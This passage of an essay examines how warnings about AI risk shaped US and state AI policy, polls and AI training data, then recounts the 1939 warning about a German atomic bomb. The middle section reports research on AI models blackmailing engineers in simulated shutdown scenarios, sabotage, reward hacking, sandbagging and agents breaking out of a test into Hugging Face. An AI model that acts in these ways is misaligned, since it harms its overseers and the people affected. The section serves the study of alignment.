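Warnings also led some states to propose laws, which opponents organised against. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. One of the bill's sponsors was linked to the Center for AI Safety, a group that warns that AI could cause human extinction. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to object on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had already written that the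 greatest risk of AI was that China would win global dominance and the West would not.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated reason was that a law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security. He may also have considered the companies' opposition, but his message doesn't show that the argument about China was decisive.

The industry then tried to stop states from making such laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and the ban's supporters ran advertisements warning against letting China "get the upper hand". The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Meanwhile, Meta paid for a group called the American Edge Project to run advertisements about the race with China. Andreessen Horowitz and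 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models.

This is the fifth channel from the first section, in which a warning mobilises its opponents. The link is well documented, because the campaigners named the bills they wanted to stop, and those bills contain the risk arguments. Without the warnings, there would have been no SB 1047 to oppose. But the companies would probably have fought other expensive rules in the same way, such as those on copyright or privacy, and Zuckerberg's testimony shows that the argument about China was available by 2018. The warnings affected when and on whom the companies spent money, but probably had less effect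 on whether they spent it.

### State laws, an accord and a dialogue

Laws passed despite the campaign. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, including through an AI model evading the control of its developer or user. New York's law, which Bores sponsored, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

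The European Union went further than either state. Its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as one of four serious risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. Arguments about AI risk almost certainly influenced the California and European texts, since nobody would have written "evading control" into a law without them. But the American laws mostly require companies to publish and report information, and do not let anyone stop a company from training a model.

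Federal rhetoric changed in 2026, after a series of accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what was supposed to be an isolated test. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump said that critics of AI were like "very negative forces" who described things that would not happen, and that he wanted America to stay ahead of China. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reported his remarks from a Reuters story. Chen writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that has its own reasons to dislike the idea of a race.

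On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The auditors resemble the outside evaluators Amodei had asked for 17 days earlier, and "super intelligence" is the term used by those warning about the technology. These similarities suggest that the warnings influenced the accord, but the accidents may have mattered more, and the companies had their own reasons to prefer a voluntary commitment to a law. The accord is unenforceable and does not slow AI development. On the day he signed it, Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI.

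A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In May, Transformer had already mentioned reports that the two governments were weighing official talks on AI, so the Hugging Face attack cannot have started them. A channel for incidents makes sense only if both governments think an AI accident in one country could hurt the other. The agreement is therefore some evidence that officials have accepted a shared danger, although each government can talk about safety and race at the same time. The dialogue's usefulness will depend on details such as whether the two countries ever let each other check what their companies are doing. In the 2013 model, information about capabilities makes a race worse, but governments could not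 enforce an agreement to slow down without it.

American AI companies have also asked governments both to work with China and to stay ahead of it. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026) pointed out that the international effort to pace AI development that people in the industry were asking for would have to include China, while Anthropic wanted to deny China advanced chips. The project called this incoherent. The two requests are not quite incoherent, since a country can negotiate with a rival and also try to keep its lead, as the United States did with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons. But officials who hear both requests can easily act only on the one that costs their own companies nothing.

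### Experiments on warnings and race messages

The best way to measure a message's effect is to show it to a randomly chosen group and compare them with people who did not see it. Few researchers have done this with messages about an AI race. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on a survey of 2,000 American adults, describes an early attempt. All the respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race between America and China was beginning. One group then read an article urging America to invest heavily and stay ahead. A second read that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. A third read the same warning with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about the good of all people. The rest read no article.

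Only the article with Musk's warning made a clear difference, reducing agreement that America should invest more in military AI by 27 per cent. The nationalist article did not measurably change support for investment or for cooperation. The Musk result is mild evidence that a warning about a race makes people less keen on it, but Hawking's very similar warning had no such effect, so the result may be due to chance or to Musk himself. The experiment also could not show the effect of talk of a race by itself, because even the people who read no article had just heard that a race was under way.

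The largest recent experiments tested a concern raised by the *Nature* editorial and many other critics, that fear of extinction distracts people from other harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed different news headlines about AI to 10,800 people across three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. However, we cannot infer from people's worries which policy they will choose.

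Messages about extinction may also be poor at getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and warnings about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. The test compared messages with one another, so it cannot show whether warnings about existential risk backfired.

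That may have changed once there was a real accident to point to. In August 2026 the research firm Engagious was running focus groups on messages about AI when the details of the Hugging Face attack became public. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that replacing remarks by Musk, Altman and Amodei with a plain account of the attack had "a sizable persuasive effect". People who had dismissed the danger as scaremongering began to take it seriously. But the focus groups included only a few people, and the researchers changed the script between rounds rather than assigning versions at random, so they could not measure the size of the effect.

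In ordinary polls, support for AI rules varies with how the question is asked. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Voters favoured rules most when the only alternative was no rules. Fifty-seven per cent preferred banning local data centres to allowing them without AI rules, but only 38 per cent wanted the ban when they could choose data centres with rules. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support testing AI for national security reasons (65 to 56 per cent) and less likely to support coordinating standards with allies (49 to 55 per cent). The same respondents answered every question, so these differences are not experimental results.

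Many Americans also want their country to lead in AI. In a survey of 2,000 people in spring 2025, 72 per cent rated American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10 for importance, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). People who knew more about AI thought leadership mattered more, but they were no more worried about China. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults a different question in June 2026, only 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats said that leading in AI was important.

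Poll results differ on whether people would put AI safety ahead of leadership in AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of voters in an April 2026 poll preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In September 2026, Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* summarised a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split, however, on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Some of them therefore believe that AI might kill everyone but still would not let another country get ahead, which is close to Vance's answer.

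## Writing about dangerous AI as training data for AI

In the cases so far, a warning does harm only if it changes what some person does. Warnings about AI may also do harm by changing how AI systems behave, because developers train these systems on text from the internet, which includes the warnings. A system that learns from them that AIs lie to their makers or resist being switched off may become more likely to do so itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Merton's bank failed because depositors believed a rumour, but self-fulfilling misalignment doesn't require anyone to believe the prediction.

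### From text to behaviour

A language model is a program that predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer trains it on hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely next time. To predict well, the model has to learn facts and also how different kinds of speakers behave, because different speakers will finish the same sentence differently.

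Developers then turn the model into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on example conversations and on judgements about which answers are better. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarises a theory in which the model learns many characters during pretraining, and post-training brings out one of them and refines it. But because the assistant is an AI, the model may fall back on how AIs are described in its pretraining text when it meets a situation the example conversations don't cover. Suppose a user tells the assistant that it will be shut down tonight, and none of the examples covered this. The pretraining text contains many stories about an AI in the same position, and the AI usually reacts badly.

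Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made this argument in a March 2025 post, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). He thought that training a powerful model to predict blog posts about the bad goals of powerful models made it more likely to adopt such goals. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models and compare remedies on small ones. If the effect was real, he wanted AI companies to apply the best remedies. He did not claim to have shown that it was real, and in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he said the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

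In January 2025 Anthropic had already published an experiment on reward hacking, or getting a good mark by exploiting a flaw in the marking instead of doing the task. Its researchers trained a model on documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it, and the model did more of it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites another 2025 study, in which invented documents written like ordinary web text strongly changed what models believed, and the beliefs changed their behaviour. In these experiments, however, researchers trained a finished model on text concentrated on one subject. Turner wanted to know what happens when such text is scattered through the rest of a model's training data.

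### Seven billion parameters and seven million bad examples

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models are small by current standards, but each still cost about $35,000 to train. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better text, a stage called midtraining. They varied only the material about AI.

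The researchers trained a baseline model on the ordinary text. For a second model, they removed nearly everything about AI and replaced it with more of the remaining text. They trained a third on the ordinary text plus documents about AIs that behave badly, and a fourth on the ordinary text plus documents about AIs that behave well. The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the tokens.

To make these documents, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, write 2,671 multiple-choice questions based on writing about AI safety. The sources included blog posts by Anthropic and Redwood Research, podcast transcripts and the whole of *AI 2027*, the scenario that Vance had read. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Other language models then wrote thousands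 of documents for each question, describing an AI in a similar situation that takes the good or the bad option and explaining why. Some documents read like research papers or news articles, and others like science fiction or summaries of film plots.

The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which a model picks the bad option. The researchers averaged it over eight versions of each question, which varied the wording and the order of the two options. They also wrote 1,503 questions from a textbook on AI safety and generated no documents for these, to check whether a model had learned anything beyond the situations in its training text.

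The table gives the scores before and after post-training. The researchers told each post-trained model that it was "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

| Training text | Before: main questions | Before: textbook questions | After: main questions | After: textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
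| Bad-AI documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Bad-AI documents added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Good-AI documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Good-AI documents added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

Before post-training, documents about well-behaved AIs cut the score from 45 to 9 per cent. The documents had almost as large an effect on the textbook questions, so the model had not simply memorised answers. Removing text about AI also lowered the score, but by much less.

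The evidence that bad examples do harm is more mixed. The baseline model scored only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the model with bad examples throughout its training scored about 50 per cent. The bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions. They had a large effect only when the researchers saved them for the end of training, after which the model picked the bad option 74 per cent of the time.

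### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues gave every model the same post-training, with about two million example conversations and then some 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The benefit of the good examples lasted, and the model that had them throughout still scored 9 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the baseline.

The model with bad examples throughout its training ended up behaving better than the baseline, at 21 per cent. The researchers suggested that a model already familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it, as other researchers have found with toxic language. But models that got the bad examples late remained worse than the baseline, at 42 or 43 per cent. Warnings on the web are spread through the bulk of the training text, much like the bad examples in the first model. The results for late exposure may still be relevant, because developers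 often save text they consider high-quality for the last part of pretraining, and that text could include some writing about AI risk.

It is also unclear how easily further training can restore a model's earlier behaviour. The first summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, from December 2025, said that harmless extra training partly undid the post-training and moved models back towards their earlier scores. The February 2026 version describes a test with 728 million tokens of coding and multiple-choice exercises, and reports no such effect.

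The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Their questions are also easy for a strong model. GPT-5.2 picked the bad option less than 1 per cent of the time when asked to be harmless, and 99 per cent of the time when asked to answer as a misaligned AI would. So the score measures whether a small model can identify what a good AI is supposed to do and tends to choose it. It can't show whether a capable system would deceive someone during a long task. OLMo 3, a model of about the same size from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 13 per cent without any of the added documents, so better ordinary training may achieve much of the same improvement.

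### Do larger models behave alike?

In March 2026 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an attempt to repeat the result on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the good-AI documents that Tice and colleagues had published, trained another on 230,000 of the bad-AI documents, and gave a third neither set. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other problems, but left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

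On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but their scores were much better and closer together. In more realistic conversations, the difference between the effects of good and bad documents mostly disappeared. Both document-trained models did at least as well as the untouched one on every such test, and on one broad benchmark the model trained on bad examples beat the model trained on good ones. Average scores also did not differ significantly on tasks in which a model acts on its own, including programming problems that it can pass only by cheating.

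The OpenAI team had no firm explanation, but suggested that either kind of document may make alignment more prominent to the model, so that it picks up good behaviour more easily in later training. They also worried that such documents may teach a model to recognise when it is being tested. They called the experiments preliminary, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. Still, no other experiment on a model of commercial size has come closer to testing Turner's claim that writing about dangerous AI can make models behave worse, and the harm did not carry over to realistic tasks.

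Two months later Anthropic appeared to report the opposite. In earlier simulations, it had given Claude control of a fictional company's email. Claude would learn that someone planned to wipe it and that this person was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail in up to 96 per cent of trials, though Anthropic said it had not seen such behaviour in real use. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. Safety training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, other training might have encouraged it, or safety training might not have covered such situations, so that the model relied on expectations from pretraining. They settled on the third explanation. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, with almost no examples of an AI using tools such as email.

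They had two main reasons for thinking that pretraining filled the gap. First, in a related test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had improved the Claude character more than the model's general idea of an AI. Second, training on stories about admirable AIs helped, even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. Training on a large set of such stories, along with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement from the documents also lasted through further training to make the model harmless.

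Anthropic used its own documents, which explained at length why an AI would act well, and followed them with safety training. OpenAI used the documents of Tice and colleagues with no safety training afterwards, so the two companies' results on text about good AIs can both be right. Only OpenAI tested text about bad AIs, so Anthropic's experiments do not show that stories about evil AIs caused the blackmail. Training on good text could reduce blackmail even if those stories did not cause it. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced it with a different method. They trained Claude on conversations in which it advised a user about an ethical dilemma, and the average rate of blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes fell from 22 to about 1 per cent. To show that the stories caused the blackmail, researchers would have to remove them from the pretraining text and train the model again.

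### "So it was Yud's fault?"

Anthropic was less careful on X, where it blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk replied, "So it was Yud's fault?" and then added, "Maybe me too." "Yud" is Yudkowsky, whom Altman had jokingly proposed for a peace prize three years earlier.

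Futurism's *Blame Game* accused Anthropic of shifting responsibility to the internet at large. This is only partly fair, because the company also said that its post-training had failed to improve the behaviour, and Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter public version of the research, focuses on this failure. But a company that chooses its own training data has an obvious reason to prefer the explanation that the text was bad. Musk's joke goes further, blaming one man who warns about evil AI rather than text about it in general. Justifying that would require knowing how much of the text safety organisations wrote, and whether their writing has the same effect as the documents in the experiments.

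Nobody seems to have measured the share of warnings in such text. The filter that Tice and colleagues used flagged 9.3 per cent of the web text, but this is not an estimate of how much people write about dangerous AI. The filter caught any document that mentioned Skynet (the computer network in the *Terminator* films), an organisation such as MIRI or OpenAI, or the word "transformer", and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". One discarded document reported a public meeting on military ethics and described a robot that looks for land mines. The researchers did not break the flagged text down by author, so although their result suggests that real text about AI affects a small model, it does not show whether warnings contributed more to that effect than films or news did.

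A rough calculation suggests that safety organisations' share of the training data is small. The researchers drew on a public collection of about 43,000 posts from LessWrong, where much of the early writing on AI risk appeared. If a post averages 2,500 tokens, the collection totals about 110 million tokens, or 0.02 per cent of 500 billion, and many of the posts are not about AI. The bad-AI documents totalled 5 billion tokens, nearly fifty times as much, and most of their effect disappeared or reversed when they were spread through training. Safety organisations also publish elsewhere, and other sites copy and discuss their work, but even ten times as much text would be only 0.2 per cent.

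However, a small share might have a large effect. Tice and colleagues point to research on deliberate poisoning, which found that the number of harmful documents an attacker must slip into training text stays almost constant as models and their training text grow. Safety writers also describe situations that hardly anyone else does. For example, a standard worry among safety researchers is that a model will deliberately do badly in a test so that its makers underestimate it. Few novelists have written about this, though many have written about a computer that refuses to be switched off. If a model learned from text to do badly on purpose, it probably learned it from safety writers.

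Kutasov and colleagues guessed that Claude had "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, but they did not trace the behaviour to particular texts. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) describes it as an open question how the effect of fiction on language models compares with that of newspapers, Reddit or Wikipedia.

The invented documents also represent real warnings poorly. In each bad-AI document, an AI faces a choice and does the wrong thing for its own reasons. An essay by Yudkowsky usually argues that such behaviour would be catastrophic, and it may contain no AI character for a model to imitate. *AI 2027* is closer to the invented documents because it narrates what its AIs do and why. In many of the good-AI documents, the AI considers deceiving its makers and decides not to, so text can describe the danger in detail and still improve a model's behaviour. The researchers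 did not test essays that make an argument without telling a story.

Without safety organisations, models would still learn about the Terminator and HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Their training data would include fewer pages about deceptive alignment, but their developers might not have tested them for blackmail. The same research community wrote the warnings, designed the tests and found the first remedies. Its tests also lead to more text about dangerous AI, because newspapers around the world reported the blackmail results. Anthropic ran its later experiments on models whose pretraining had ended before it published those results, so they could not have learned about the scenario from the results or the news coverage.

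On present evidence, I think the charge against safety organisations is weak. Text about dangerous AI probably affects models to some degree, but nobody has shown that these organisations' own writing made any model in use more dangerous. Researchers could settle the matter by training models on a large dataset with and without that writing, leaving the fiction and journalism in both versions, and comparing the finished models on realistic tasks.

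### Filtering, adding and labelling

A developer who worries about this text can filter it out. In the experiment, filtering alone lowered the score after post-training from 34 to 28 per cent, while adding good examples lowered it to 9, and doing both lowered it to 7. Filtering also removes useful text. A model that has never encountered deception by an AI may not recognise it, and certainly could not help anyone do research on AI safety.

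Adding good examples is cheap. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 to generate a billion tokens, and adding half that number of tokens at the end of pretraining was enough to bring the score down to 9 per cent after post-training. The models lost an average of two to four percentage points in tests of general ability. Good examples also did not protect the models from the known problem of emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit starts to behave badly in general. For example, when the researchers trained the models to give harmful medical advice, all of them began to misbehave more widely, whatever text they had been pretrained on.

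It is unclear which examples of good AI behaviour work. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but it helped far less than documents about the situations in the test. When Anthropic added about 12,000 stories to its other documents, misbehaviour fell further, by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and they described the AI's reasons and inner life. Larger models may learn more from such stories, or Anthropic's may have been better written for the purpose. Kutasov and colleagues said they were uncertain what makes a story work.

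Labelling is a compromise in which the developer keeps the harmful text but puts a special marker on it during pretraining, then steers the finished model away from producing the kind of text that follows the marker. The model keeps its knowledge of bad behaviour but learns to treat it as separate. SafeLM, one of the projects that *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* surveys, combined labelling with filtering, rewriting unsafe documents as safer ones, and added lessons in refusing harmful requests. Someone still has to decide which text to mark, which can be hard because an essay that warns about deceptive AI shares much of its vocabulary with a story that celebrates it.

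The developer controls all these remedies and can apply them to the whole training set at once. A writer who stays silent removes a few thousand tokens out of trillions, and gives up whatever good the warning would have done for officials, researchers and the public. If every safety organisation stopped writing, the films and newspaper articles would remain, and developers would still need the same remedies.

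The case for restraint is stronger for some technical details. Tice and colleagues gave the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. Such passages could give a model useful information whatever it has learned about how AIs behave, and examples of AIs behaving well would not remove that information. Developers can filter out these passages without losing much else. Authors can also ask web crawlers to skip the page, though not every crawler complies.

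## The 1939 warning about a German atomic bomb

In 1939, refugee physicists warned the American government that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project grew out of that warning, and advisers borrowed its name in 2024 when they asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI. By 1945 the United States had built a bomb, while Germany had not managed even a working reactor. Historians can now read the records of both programmes, so they can check the 1939 warning against the facts far better than anyone can yet check similar warnings about AI.

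### A letter about uranium

Shortly before Christmas 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium atoms split in two when neutrons hit them. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that this process, fission, releases enormous energy. It also releases more neutrons, which can split further atoms. Such a chain reaction could supply heat for a power station or, if it spread fast enough, cause a huge explosion.

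Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, was studying chain reactions in New York with the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi. He and two other Hungarians, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, first wanted to keep Germany from getting uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. They approached Albert Einstein because he knew the queen of Belgium, according to the Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020). The plan soon grew into a letter to President Roosevelt, which Szilárd helped draft and Einstein signed.

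Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939 and reprinted by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), is more cautious than its reputation suggests and contains no request to build a bomb. Einstein expected uranium to become an important source of energy soon. He thought it conceivable, "though much less certain", that it could also make extremely powerful bombs, and imagined one carried by boat destroying a whole port. He had little evidence about Germany. It had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and a senior German official's son worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments. Einstein suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of ore and find money for their experiments, partly from private donors.

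Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt's, agreed to deliver the letter. War broke out in Europe on 1 September, and Sachs did not see the president until 11 October. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy, describes Roosevelt as noncommittal that day and worried about the cost. Sachs returned for breakfast the next morning and persuaded him. On 19 October Roosevelt told Einstein that he had set up a committee. Gosling attributes the decision to Roosevelt's belief that the country could not risk letting Hitler alone have such bombs.

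### Six thousand dollars

The Advisory Committee on Uranium first met two days later, under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. In November it recommended that the government buy four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide for Fermi and Szilárd's experiments. The first payment, of $6,000, came in February 1940. University laboratories did most of the research during 1939 and 1940, and private foundations paid for most of it.

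Officials had technical reasons to go slowly. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. A bomb would need the rare uranium-235, which is chemically identical and almost exactly as heavy, so separating the two is extremely difficult. With the electromagnetic method as it stood in 1940, one machine would have needed 27,000 years to produce a gram. Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records that even after further experiments in spring 1940, Fermi and his colleagues had neither proved nor disproved that a chain reaction was possible.

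In June 1940, with France about to fall, Roosevelt took less than ten minutes to approve the engineer Vannevar Bush's proposal for a National Defense Research Committee to organise science for the war. Bush took over the uranium work. For security reasons, he barred foreign-born scientists from the Uranium Committee, including the people who had given the warning, and blocked further articles on uranium from being published.

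By early 1941 some American physicists had lost patience. Karl Compton, who was working on radar, told Bush that Germany was undoubtedly making progress and that Briggs was too slow. Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the programme. Its committee, under Karl's brother Arthur, replied in May that the United States could not have a bomb before 1945. It discussed a bomb only in connection with slow neutrons, although a bomb that relied on them would blow itself apart before much of the uranium had split. A second report in July predicted no immediate applications either, and the American government still had no plan to build a bomb nearly two years after Einstein signed the letter.

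### The report from Britain

Frisch had meanwhile moved to Britain, where he and another refugee, Rudolf Peierls, studied the effect of fast neutrons on fairly pure uranium-235. In spring 1940 the British government set up a group of scientists to investigate. Its code name, MAUD, came from a telegram sent by the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. Frisch's colleagues thought the words "Maud Ray Kent" were a secret message about atoms, but they referred to the former governess of Bohr's children, according to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*.

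The MAUD Committee concluded that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would cause an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry a bomb of this size, and that it could be ready in about two years. A draft of the report reached Bush in July 1941, a few days after the second disappointing report from the Academy. The British also sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to make sure the Americans had understood (Wellerstein 2014, *A bomb without Einstein?*).

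On 9 October Bush presented the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to hurry but not to start production without asking him again. On 6 November Arthur Compton's committee largely confirmed the findings. It estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and that separating enough of it would cost between $50 million and $100 million. A month later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt returned the committee's findings in January 1942 with a handwritten "OK".

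After that the programme grew quickly. In May 1942 Bush's advisers could not tell which of four methods of making bomb material was best, so they recommended all four. The army then took over. Its headquarters in New York gave the Manhattan Project its name, and General Leslie Groves took command in September. On 2 December Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a pile containing 400 tons of graphite, a hundred times as much as the Uranium Committee had asked for in 1939. At the end of December Roosevelt approved full-scale factories. The programme cost about $2.2 billion in total.

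Fear of an enemy bomb appears in the records long after the letter. For example, Compton told the government in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that "we must not risk giving an enemy nation the advantage" of using fission first. His committee gave this as a reason for immediate, intensive work.

### What Germany was doing

Einstein was right to suspect that Germany had started a nuclear project. *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg’s last reactor experiment* (Park, Robertson et al., 2026) dates the project to April 1939, about four months before his letter. The army and the Reich Research Council each gathered a group of physicists that month, and the army took control of all nuclear research when the war began.

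But in 1942, after military setbacks, the German government lowered the priority of its atomic bomb project. According to the notes in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the project had failed by the middle of that year without getting beyond the laboratory. The American programme became large only as the German one shrank, and Roosevelt approved the factories about six months after the race had in effect ended.

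Park and colleagues also calculated how close the Germans came to a working reactor. In April 1945 the physicist Werner Heisenberg hung 664 cubes of uranium in a tank of heavy water in the village of Haigerloch. A reactor keeps itself going if each fission leads, on average, to at least one more. In a computer model of Heisenberg's reactor, each fission led to only 0.94 more on average. The model came close to reproducing a measurement Heisenberg made at the time, which is a good reason to trust it.

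Heisenberg claimed after the war that a little more uranium would probably have been enough for a working reactor. Park and colleagues found that he would have needed about twice as much uranium and 2.2 times as much heavy water, which was more of both than Germany had. Graphite could not have replaced the heavy water, because German manufacturers made it from coal that contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons. Park and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a reactor of either kind during the war. A uranium-235 bomb does not require a reactor, but it does require industrial-scale separation plants, and Germany had none.

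The Americans had little reliable information about any of this until the Alsos mission, a team that looked for German nuclear scientists and documents as the Allied armies advanced in 1944. A 1994 newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists claims that British atomic scientists learned in the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, made little effort to tell their American colleagues, and failed to convince them when they did. If this is true, fear of a German bomb continued to motivate the Manhattan Project for more than a year after some British scientists knew that fear was out of date.

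### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project because he wanted the Allies to be able to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapon, in early 1944 and left that December. He gave his reasons for leaving in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). In March 1944, Groves came to dinner with James Chadwick, who led the British scientists, and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat was shocked, because the Soviets were allies and thousands of them were dying every day in the war against Germany. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he asked to go home.

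Rotblat also wondered why so many other scientists stayed, although they too had joined because of Germany. Most often they told him they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought that these scientists were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

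Fear of a German bomb had brought the scientists together, but they now had other reasons to continue, so Richard Feynman was typical in carrying on after Germany's defeat. Groves had even less reason to stop, because he had aimed from the start to have a bomb ready for use in the war.

Rotblat wrote his account from memory, published it forty years after the events, and it reflects well on him. His biographer, Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated", though no less noble. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that some of his own papers contradict parts of the account. In an interview transcript published by the National Security Archive, Rotblat said he had doubted from the beginning whether his presence at Los Alamos was justified, but had stayed in case the Germans found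 a shortcut.

Documents from the time can mislead too. Before Rotblat left, security officers showed Chadwick a file accusing Rotblat of planning to give atomic secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat called the file rubbish, except for its account of some meetings with a friend that had broken a security rule. The chief of intelligence admitted that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. If Rotblat's account is true, a historian who relied only on the official explanation from 1944 would get his motive wrong.

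Szilárd stayed with the project, but in July 1945 he drafted a petition to President Truman. It asked the government to tell Japan the terms of surrender and give it a chance to accept them before using an atomic bomb. Seventy scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge, Tennessee, signed it, but officials never passed it on to Truman. Szilárd's warning about Germany had reached Roosevelt in 1939, when listening to it required little of him. The petition challenged the government's own plans for a weapon that was nearly ready and on which it had already spent about $2 billion.

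### What reached Moscow

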